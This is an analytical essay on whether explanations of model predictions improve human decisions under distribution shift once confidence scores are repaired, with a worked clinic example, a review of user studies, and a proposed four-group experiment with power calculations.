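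A cautious developer could display 70% confidence on records with the code. Staff would then judge those cases themselves and be right on 84% of all cases, whether or not the code's meaning had changed. If it had not changed, that would be 6 points below the 90% they would have reached by following the model. The developer would also need a reason to suspect this field in particular, because lowering the score to 70% on every record would lead staff to ignore the model completely and be right on only 75% of cases.

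Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general form of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between inputs and answers. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift does this. But the same data can be compatible with both, and the classifier's error rate then depends on which assumption is true.

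*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies prediction sets that must reach their target coverage for each possible answer separately. In its construction, some inputs can have a particular answer in one world but never in the other. The paper shows that a label-free method valid in both worlds must include that answer for many of those inputs, which makes its sets needlessly large in the world where that answer never occurs. More unlabelled data does not help, because it only describes the inputs more precisely.

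These are worst cases, and label-free methods often work when a shift also affects the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on source data. They then estimate target accuracy as the share of target cases above the same threshold. On a wide range of image and text shifts, their estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. At the clinic, however, the method would give the same estimate before and after the change, because the confidence scores are the same.

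*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on new cases while staying right on known source cases, which is easier when the new cases are unfamiliar. It detected many harmful shifts without labels. But when only the relation between inputs and answers changed, the model's accuracy collapsed and the monitor's reading stayed the same as it had been without a shift.

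A real clinic might get some warning. Patients who come for routine checks are probably healthier than those with suspected disease, so blood tests and other fields would change too. A monitor could detect this, but it would still need an assumption or some labels to work out how the model's accuracy had changed.

### What the explanation contributes

The explanation depends only on the record and the model, so it is also identical in both worlds and contains no information about the code's new meaning. The staff supply that information, and the explanation helps them apply it to the right predictions. Staff who had not heard of the change would probably be reassured that the model relied on a doctor's suspicion, and they would stay at 74%.

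Staff who have heard of the change can see the code in the record for themselves, but they may not know whether the model uses it. If they think there is a probability q that it does, they should expect its accuracy on those records to be

0.5q + 0.9(1 − q)

This is below their own 75% only if q is above 37.5%, so staff who think q is lower will keep following the model. If they overruled the model and it turned out to ignore the code, they would lose 6 points. An accurate explanation removes this uncertainty.

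This is consistent with Proposition 1, because the ideal agent who gains nothing from an explanation already knows that the model is right on only half the records with the code. The staff know how the code is related to the disease, and the explanation shows them how the model gets from the record to its prediction. From these two facts they can infer that the prediction is unreliable without seeing any labelled cases.

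How much can a rational person do without that knowledge? Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study someone who knows how accurate her own judgement is and how it relates to an AI's predictions, but not how those predictions relate to the truth. She wants a way of using the AI that can never leave her worse off on average than ignoring it. If she knew the missing relation, almost any new information in the predictions would help her. Without it, she must be willing to assume that the predictions have at least some positive relation to the truth. For numerical predictions, she must also assume that

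largest covariance between her errors and the AI's < smallest covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth × share of the variance in her judgements that is noise

The condition always holds if the two sets of errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If they are positively correlated, the condition becomes stricter as her own judgement improves. In data from forecasting and social science, people's errors were positively correlated with those of language models. Byun and Wilder do not study explanations, but an explanation could help such a person by showing which predictions rest on something she knows to be unreliable.

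She still has to interpret the explanation as information about the model. A staff member who sees the referral code highlighted might take it as a sign that the patient is ill. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses algorithms that choose which features of a case to show a person. If the person also considers why the algorithm chose them, the best algorithm becomes more complex, and its choices may confuse people who take the features at face value.

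### Labels or a single notice instead

A defender of repair could reply that a few labels would solve the clinic's problem. The clinic could check the correct diagnosis for 25 recent patients with the code. The model should be right on 22 or 23 of them if its accuracy is still 90%, and on 12 or 13 if it has fallen to 50%. If the clinic treats 18 or fewer correct predictions as an alarm, it has about a 1% chance of a false alarm and a slightly smaller chance of missing the drop. The estimate is only accurate to within about 20 percentage points, but that is enough to show that staff do better alone. The developer can then lower the score on these records, and the explanation is no longer needed.

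This works if correct diagnoses arrive quickly and someone thinks to check the code. A random sample of 25 patients would include only about ten with the code, and the same alarm rule would miss the drop about half the time. If the clinic tested each of 200 fields separately, it should expect about two false alarms even if nothing had changed. The developer can learn where to look from staff who know about the new meaning, or from an explanation that shows which fields the model uses most. Until the clinic has the correct diagnoses, following the model produces 100 more wrong decisions per 1,000 patients than acting on the explanation would.

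Guaranteeing coverage takes more labelled cases than raising an alarm. Han and colleagues' procedure uses labelled target cases to set a separate threshold for each diagnosis. To guarantee 90% coverage with 95% certainty for two diagnoses, it needs at least 42 cases of each. If one diagnosis has fewer cases, the procedure includes that diagnosis in every patient's set.

Another reply is that the clinic could tell staff once that the model relies on the referral code. Those who know of the change would then overrule it on all 400 records and reach 84% without reading an explanation for each patient. People tend to generalise from individual explanations anyway. *ExSum* (2022) points out that when explanations of single images show a model relying on a watermark, people conclude that it will do so in any image with a watermark. Guo and colleagues note that a summary of the model's accuracy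 that is the same for every case can be more useful than a more informative explanation if it leads people to make better use of what only they know.

A notice is enough if staff can see the code and the model relies on it whenever it appears. Suppose instead that the model relied on the code in only half of the 400 cases and was still right on 90% of the others. Staff who followed the notice would overrule the model in those other cases too, and would get 30 fewer right than if they had an explanation for each case. A notice is also less useful if the model relies on dozens of fields and nobody knows which will change next, since staff may have forgotten it by the time it matters. Even when a notice is enough, it is itself an explanation of the model. The clinic may therefore not need an explanation for every patient, but this doesn't show that a confidence score is enough.

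### When a correct score is not enough

So far, premise 3 fails at the clinic because nobody can produce the correct score without labels. Premise 5 still holds, because a score of 50% with the code and 90% without it would give staff the same 84% as the explanation.

Premise 5 fails if staff know something about individual patients that the model's input leaves out. Suppose the code now covers both kinds of referral. Of the 400 patients who have it, 200 come with suspected disease and 200 for a routine check. The record does not show why a patient was referred, but staff find out by talking to the patient. The model is right on 90% of the patients with suspected disease and 50% of the routine-check patients. Staff are right on 75% of each group.

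| Display | Suspected disease (200) | Routine check (200) | No code (600) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score, always 90% | 180 | 100 | 540 | 82% |
| Correct score, 70% with the code and 90% without | 150 | 150 | 540 | 84% |
| Correct score and explanation | 180 | 150 | 540 | 87% |

The model cannot distinguish the two kinds of referral, so its correct confidence is 70% for every patient with the code. Staff who see only that score use their own judgement on all 400. Once they learn that the model treats the code as a sign of suspected disease, they can follow the model when a doctor did suspect the disease and overrule it when the visit was routine. The explanation adds 3 points even though the score is already correct, and more labels would not change the score unless the input changed. One notice about the code would add the same 3 points.

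The clinic could remove this advantage by recording the reason for each referral and using it to recalibrate the score. Staff would have to enter the reason before the model gives its score, as in the scheme that fits the score to the doctor's own suspicion. This is practical for one field that someone has already identified, but not for everything a person might notice about a patient.

To test whether people have relevant information that a model's input lacks, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing how well an ideal agent performs with the input alone and with the input plus people's decisions. If the decisions improve the agent's performance, people have such information. Guo and colleagues' framework for information complementarities can similarly measure how much human decisions add to an AI's predictions. However, a gain over the predictions alone could also mean that the model used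 its input poorly.

### Whether people recognise a bad cue

All these calculations assume that people understand the explanation and act on it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI's predictions. Participants overruled the AI when they had a strong opinion about the answer, when the explanation relied on features they thought irrelevant, or when they recognised a general limitation of AI. Staff at the clinic would have to reason about the features. But in this small study, explanations that showed each feature's contribution did not improve decisions, and they made people rely more on wrong predictions.

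Showing two similar training cases, with the AI's predictions and the correct answers, worked better. This could backfire at the clinic, where similar training cases would show that the code had predicted the disease well.

Older experiments directly tested whether people can spot a model that relies on an irrelevant cue. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) describes a classifier that learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds, because every bird in the training images was in front of sky and every dog was in front of bamboo. People who saw heat maps explaining its predictions gave it widely varying ratings and did not clearly reject it.

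*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up with 200 participants, some of whom were warned that a dog-breed classifier might rely on irrelevant cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Display | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
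|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, but no group rejected it. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the model. Concept scores measure how strongly a named feature, such as a striped pattern, affects the prediction, so someone has to suspect the feature first. In the researchers' separate tests on X-rays, heat maps often highlighted a hospital tag even when the model did not rely on it. Clinic staff who used such maps could overrule good predictions.

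The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 trial in *JAMA* in which medical expertise did not solve the problem. In the trial, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure using X-rays and other clinical information. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as bone density. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

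| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased models. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial does not rule out a useful effect. Sarah Jabbour, who led it, told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and expected clinicians to notice the problem. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that clinicians' limited knowledge of AI may have been one reason they did not. A clinician who saw highlighted bones also had to work out that the model was responding to age, whereas the explanation at the clinic names the referral code.

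If the clinic's staff, like these clinicians, recovered only a fifth of the accuracy lost on the 400 records, they would be right on 55% of those records instead of 75%. Their overall accuracy would be 76%, compared with 84% in the example and 75% without the model.

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) describes a more recent experiment, in which 59 people saw a simulated AI judge whether someone near railway tracks was in danger. Each explanation consisted of five other images that the AI supposedly treated as similar. If all five had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was relying on the background, which was irrelevant. An instruction video had warned participants in advance that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

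Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100, and gave higher ratings when the images matched in relevant features, such as the person's distance from the tracks (60.1, compared with 48.5 when the distance varied). Matching backgrounds made no significant difference (55.0, compared with 53.6). Only five participants rated the AI at least 5 points lower when the backgrounds matched, while 14 rated it at least 5 points higher. The study measured ratings, not decisions, and participants had to infer the AI's reliance on the background by comparing several images. Staff at the clinic would have a more explicit explanation and already know that the cue had become unreliable. In these experiments, the only group that rejected the flawed model had both a warning and concept scores, which put it closest to the position of the clinic's staff.

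## Experiments with explanations and confidence on shifted cases

If the artefact hypothesis is right, explanations should improve people's decisions on shifted cases while the displayed confidence is miscalibrated, but not once the calibration is repaired. Most user studies of explanations cannot test this because their test cases come from the same data as the training cases.

### How people treat shifted cases

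Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) describe their study, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, as the first attempt to build distribution shift into a user study of AI-assisted decisions. They trained a simple linear classifier for each of three tasks on source cases only.

| Task | Source cases | Target cases |
|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant released before trial be rearrested or miss the court date? | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
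| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | Aged 26 or over | Under 26 |
| Which of five professions does a short biography describe? | 281 characters or more | Shorter |

The classifiers' accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower on target cases than on source cases in the two crime tasks, and about 7 points lower on the biographies. Each participant judged ten source and ten target cases. Some saw a static explanation, which used colour to mark the features that counted for or against the predicted answer. Others could also change the features, for example by making a defendant older, and see whether the prediction changed. Neither display included a confidence score.

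People given interactive explanations were no more accurate than people given static ones, although in the crime tasks they found the explanations more useful. They were more likely to name age and race as important and less likely to identify the features that were informative in the data. They also made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Both groups saw explanations, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding an explanation to a bare prediction.

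On source cases, people with the model's help did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On target cases the gap was smaller, and in the crime tasks people occasionally did slightly better than the model. The gap would have narrowed even if people hadn't noticed when the model was less reliable, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that they did. Suppose people are right on 62% of both source and target cases, while the model's accuracy falls from 68% to 58%. They go from 6 points behind the model to 4 points ahead without doing anything differently. The choice of cases also favoured this result, because Liu and colleagues drew five random samples of test cases and kept the one with the largest drop in the model's accuracy.

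How often people accepted wrong predictions is better evidence. In the crime tasks, they did so less often on target cases than on source cases, as one would hope. With the biographies, however, people agreed with the model more on target cases, possibly because a short biography gives the reader, like the model, less information.

Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) also tested reliance under covariate shift. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that Chiang and Yin's participants relied on the model more on shifted cases, where its predictions were worse. Together with the biographies, this result makes it hard to believe that people reliably become more sceptical when the data change. Relying more on the model can still be right, if the shift lowers a person's own accuracy by more than the model's.

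*Warnings and Endorsements* offers a simpler account, in which people hardly distinguish ordinary cases from outliers, meaning cases unlike the training data. Participants adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions, and the best adjustment was larger for outliers. Those who saw both kinds of case made adjustments that were too similar. On average, their adjusted predictions were 143% to 176% farther from the best prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind.

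In a second experiment, the researchers added a warning when a case's features were outliers and an endorsement when they were not. The warning alone reduced the distance by 35%, the endorsement alone by 28%, and both together by 49%. If the same reduction applied to the first experiment, people who saw a mixture would still be about 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind. The warning is partly a crude confidence score and partly an explanation, since people learn from it that the model may be wrong and why. The experiment therefore supports telling people about shift, but doesn't favour either confidence scores or explanations.

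People may also learn to recognise unfamiliar inputs from a score alone. Park and colleagues' health apps displayed a score for how closely an input resembled the training data. At the end of each part of the study, participants saw five new examples and had to pick the ones that would receive a high score. The overlap between their choices and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.75 for photographs and about 0.65 for sounds and movement data.

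Lai and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare an explanation with no explanation under distribution shift, but their participants wrote rules instead of judging cases. The 240 participants acted as moderators of an online forum and listed keywords for which they trusted a model to detect toxic comments. The model's predictions then applied only to comments containing one of those words. One version of the model was trained on comments from the same community and the other on comments from elsewhere.

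Participants' rules made both versions more precise, meaning that a larger share of the comments they flagged were toxic. The shifted version still did worse than keyword rules with no model. Explanations helped people find good rules more efficiently, and there was weak evidence that they made the work more pleasant. These benefits matter for volunteers with thousands of comments to check, but they are different from catching errors that a confidence score hides, and the experiment did not vary confidence.

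### Adding explanations to a confidence score

Several studies have compared confidence with explanations on unshifted data. In *Why not both?* (2025), participants guessed whether people in the US census earned more than $100,000 a year. (The paper's abstract gives 120 participants and its methods section 112.) They guessed, saw the model's advice and guessed again. Each group saw everything the previous one saw and something more:

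- the prediction
- the probability the model gave it
- how often the model detects each of the two answers
- an explanation showing how much each feature mattered

Showing confidence alone improved accuracy, mainly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. Explanations improved participants' understanding of the model, helping them identify the important features, work out what would change a prediction, and guess what the model would predict. However, the 2023 preprint of *Why not both?* reports no significant difference between the displays on the part of the final test about recognising wrong predictions. The whole test had only nine questions, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

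The researchers don't seem to have repaired the confidence scores, but the scores were probably not far wrong. Half the predictions had a confidence of at least 80% and the other half were between 50% and 65%, so the average must have been between 65% and 82.5%, and the model was right on 75% of the cases. There was no planned shift, and the researchers removed an accidental one by leaving out people whose salaries in the 1994 census data no longer made sense to a modern reader. Explanations therefore did not clearly improve accuracy when people already had a roughly correct score on familiar data, as the artefact hypothesis predicts. But every group with an explanation also had the confidence score, so the study cannot show whether explanations would have helped more without it.

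Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect of explanations depends on the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved inferring the missing panel of a pattern. Accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after people saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. People's confidence in their own answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation, even though accuracy did not improve.

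A second experiment divided 100 people into five groups, and showed some of them the probability of each possible answer. All four kinds of AI help were much better than none, and they did not differ significantly from each other. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% of those who saw written explanations. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055), and the probabilities and written explanations came from different AI models.

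The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 people in each group. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers chose ten questions, six of which it had answered correctly.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
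| Answer and explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's own explanations beat its probabilities by 25.5 points, the largest advantage for explanations in any of these studies. About 20 of those points came from people accepting right answers more often, and only 5 from correcting wrong ones. The artefact hypothesis concerns explanations that expose hidden errors, but these mostly convinced people of correct answers. An LSAT explanation is an argument, so the reader can check each step against the question, which she can't do with a probability.

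This is a limited problem for premise 5. Cohen and colleagues did not shift the data or repair the probabilities. Their selection of questions may even have made the probabilities less well calibrated, because if ChatGPT-5 normally gets more than 60% of such questions right, probabilities that matched its normal accuracy would be too high on these ten. People who saw the probabilities also scored below the 60% they would have got by always accepting the AI's answer. With a confidence score that perfectly separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, they could have got that 60% plus any of the remaining questions they could solve themselves. No group saw both the probabilities and an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either would still have helped once people had the other.

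People saw both explanations and confidence scores in a trivia tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Teams drawn from 23 experienced players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw two AI agents' answers, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and gave a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other correctly answered nitrogen, with 87% confidence and a clear explanation. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept its answer.

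The example is typical in that, when players and agents disagreed, choosing the answer by its stated confidence did little better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. However, players tended to trust explanations with quotations or wording that resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the agent was right.

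The question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI and of people, which made the questions harder than ordinary trivia, but the tournament included no ordinary questions for comparison. Gor and colleagues also did not randomize which explanations cited clues. An agent may cite clues more easily when it knows the answer, and its explanation would then seem more persuasive partly because the answer was better.

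Repair might have helped here more than the result suggests. The 16 agents came from different developers, and 93% from one may not mean the same as 93% from another, so rescaling each agent separately can change which of two agents is more confident. If the first agent is right 70% of the time when it states 93%, and the second is right 85% of the time when it states 87%, nitrogen would have the higher score after repair. The players never saw repaired scores, so the explanations might have been valuable partly because the scores shown were poorly calibrated.

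### What random highlighting implies

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments and estimated how much each type of explanation changed people's accuracy. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine in one experiment and whether reviews of books and beers were positive in the other.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map of important words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
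| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Positive or negative reviews | Four types, two datasets | −2 to +1 | Within 3 points of zero |

Highlighting random words gives the reader no information about the review or the model, yet it produced about 70% of the benefit of the real heat map. The remaining 3-point difference could be due to chance, since the two intervals overlap. Without the random condition, the experiment would have looked like good evidence that people use the content of explanations.

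One likely reason is that any highlighting makes a prediction look better supported, so people accept it more often. Suppose a model is right on 85% of reviews and a reader on her own is right on 50%. If she accepts the model's answer on an extra 20% of reviews, chosen at random, her accuracy rises by 0.2 × 35 = 7 points. Random highlighting may also have helped by making people read more slowly.

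As with exaggerated confidence scores, accepting the model's answers more often helps only while the model is more accurate than the reader, so a shift could turn the gain into a loss. In the earlier example with the object and background pictures, by contrast, a random explanation helped because it led the reader to overrule an overconfident model more often. An empty explanation can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on whether people start out trusting the model too little or too much, and on whether the explanation raises or lowers that trust, so a good result on source data does not predict the result under shift.

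This is encouraging for the artefact hypothesis. If the benefit comes from a change in how much people trust the model, an accurate statement of the model's reliability should provide the same benefit more safely. *Why not both?* summarises the original fake-review study and reports that people did best when they saw the prediction with information about its reliability, and slightly worse when they saw it with a heat map.

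The second task also seems to fit, since the comparison group already saw the model's confidence and explanations added almost nothing. But the two tasks differ in more than the display. People are poor at detecting fake reviews and good at telling whether a review is positive, and Guo and colleagues found that the explanations in the second task contained hardly any useful information that people's own judgements lacked. Those explanations might not have helped even without a confidence score. Neither task involved a planned distribution shift.

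### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared raw and repaired confidence, each with and without an explanation, on shifted cases. Two come close. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compares people who saw well-calibrated confidence with people who saw miscalibrated confidence, and tests extra support for judging how far to trust the AI. With well-calibrated confidence, the support made no detectable difference to how often people adopted the AI's answers or how much their accuracy improved. With an underconfident AI, it lowered a rating of the AI from 4.99 to 4.42. This fits the artefact hypothesis, which predicts that explanations matter only when the confidence is wrong. But the support did not explain individual predictions, and the researchers varied the confidence without shifting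 the data.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes a fact-checking experiment that varied the type of explanation, the AI's certainty and whether the AI was right. Crossing explanations with high and low confidence is different from crossing them with calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, because an AI that reports 60% confidence on hard claims and 95% on easy ones may be perfectly calibrated on both.

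The missing experiment needs four groups, all judging the same target cases with the same predictions:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | Group A | Group B |
| Repaired confidence | Group C | Group D |

The value of the explanation is B − A with raw confidence and D − C with repaired confidence, where each letter stands for the group's accuracy. The test of the hypothesis is the interaction, the difference between these two values:

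interaction = (B − A) − (D − C)

In the example with the object and background pictures, the interaction for the face-value reader would be 5 points (12.5 − 7.5) after average recalibration, and 12.5 points if the repaired score also separated the two kinds of picture.

If p is the typical accuracy and d the interaction the experimenter wants to detect, the number of independent judgements per group for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is

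n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The formula includes a factor of 4 because the interaction combines four group averages, each with its own random error. With p at 75% and d at 5 points, n is about 2,350 judgements per group, or 9,400 in all. Detecting a 5-point difference between just two groups would take about 1,180 judgements in each. Cohen and colleagues had 200 judgements in each group, so even if these had been independent, their experiment could reliably detect only an interaction of at least about 17 points.

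Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person judges k cases and the correlation between one person's results is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With 20 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group then needs about 4,600 judgements from 230 people, and the whole experiment needs 920 people. Recruiting that many online workers is easy, but a study of clinicians would need twice as many as the 2023 *JAMA* trial of biased models. Showing every participant all four displays would need fewer people. However, Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to discount an overconfident AI, and participants would carry that habit over to the repaired scores.

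The repair should leave the model's predictions unchanged. Replacing a single network with an ensemble would improve both the predictions and the confidence scores, so researchers couldn't tell which improvement had made the explanations less useful. Recalibrating on labelled cases from the target distribution avoids this problem, as long as participants judge different cases. Most hospitals couldn't recalibrate this way, but doing so in an experiment tests whether explanations still help when people see a well-calibrated confidence score, separately from whether anyone can produce such a score in practice.

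Groups B and D must also see the same explanations. Written explanations need particular care because their wording can reveal the model's confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) changed how much uncertainty a language model's explanations expressed. People's confidence in the answers then matched the model's accuracy better and distinguished better between right and wrong answers. The effect appeared again with a different prompt and 81 more participants. If an explanation contains a phrase such as "I am not sure", group B is in effect seeing a partly repaired score, and the estimated interaction will be too small.

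Two more groups should see random explanations, one with raw confidence and one with repaired confidence. Park and colleagues suggest a similar control for their own display, assigning the scores at random and seeing how much people's trust still follows them.

### Which results would count for or against the hypothesis

Different results can produce the same interaction, so the interaction alone is not conclusive. The table shows some possible results as percentages of correct decisions.

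| A: raw | B: raw, explanation | C: repaired | D: repaired, explanation | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 5 | Supports the hypothesis |
| 70 | 75 | 75 | 80 | 0 | The explanation adds something the repaired score lacks |
| 70 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 0 | Explanations do not help, so repair has no benefit to remove |
| 70 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 5 | Repair removes the benefit but puts nothing in its place |
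| 70 | 70 | 75 | 80 | −5 | The explanation helps only when the score is correct |

The artefact hypothesis requires the first pattern. Explanations must help people who see raw confidence and add almost nothing for people who see repaired confidence. People who see the repaired score without an explanation must also do at least as well as people who see the raw score with one. The fourth pattern has the same interaction but would count against replacing explanations with repair.

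"Almost nothing" also needs a numerical limit, because an experiment could fail to find a significant difference between C and D if it was too small. With 2,350 independent judgements per group, the 95% margin of error for that difference is about 2.5 points, so an estimate of zero would rule out a remaining benefit larger than that. An experimenter who considered 2 points valuable would need more participants.

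The second pattern would refute the hypothesis for the repair tested, but a defender could reply that the repair was too weak, as average recalibration was in the picture example. The experimenter could test this reply by adding a score that uses the same cue as the explanation, for example with separate confidence levels for "object" and "background". If the explanation still helped people who saw that score, it must be providing something else, such as an argument they could check or a way to use what they knew about the case. The experiment should therefore include people who have such knowledge. Online workers judging unfamiliar medical images could produce the first pattern because they have no knowledge of their own to combine with an explanation.

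An interaction can also arise because there are fewer errors left to correct. Suppose an explanation prevents a fifth of people's mistakes. It raises accuracy by 6 percentage points if they are right 70% of the time without it, and by 3 points if a repaired score has already raised their accuracy to 85%. The interaction is 3 points, although the explanation prevents the same share of mistakes in both cases. Reporting the share of errors prevented alongside the change in percentage points would show this.

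The cost of the experiment depends most on whether explanations help at all. In the *JAMA* trial, the benefit of heat maps with biased models was only about 2.3 points. If repair removed a benefit of that size entirely, detecting the interaction would take about 11,100 independent judgements per group. It makes sense to run groups A and B first, on several kinds of shift and with the random explanation as a control. If the real explanation did no better than the random one, the experimenter would know that its content was not helping people find the model's errors, and could spend the rest of the budget testing better explanations.
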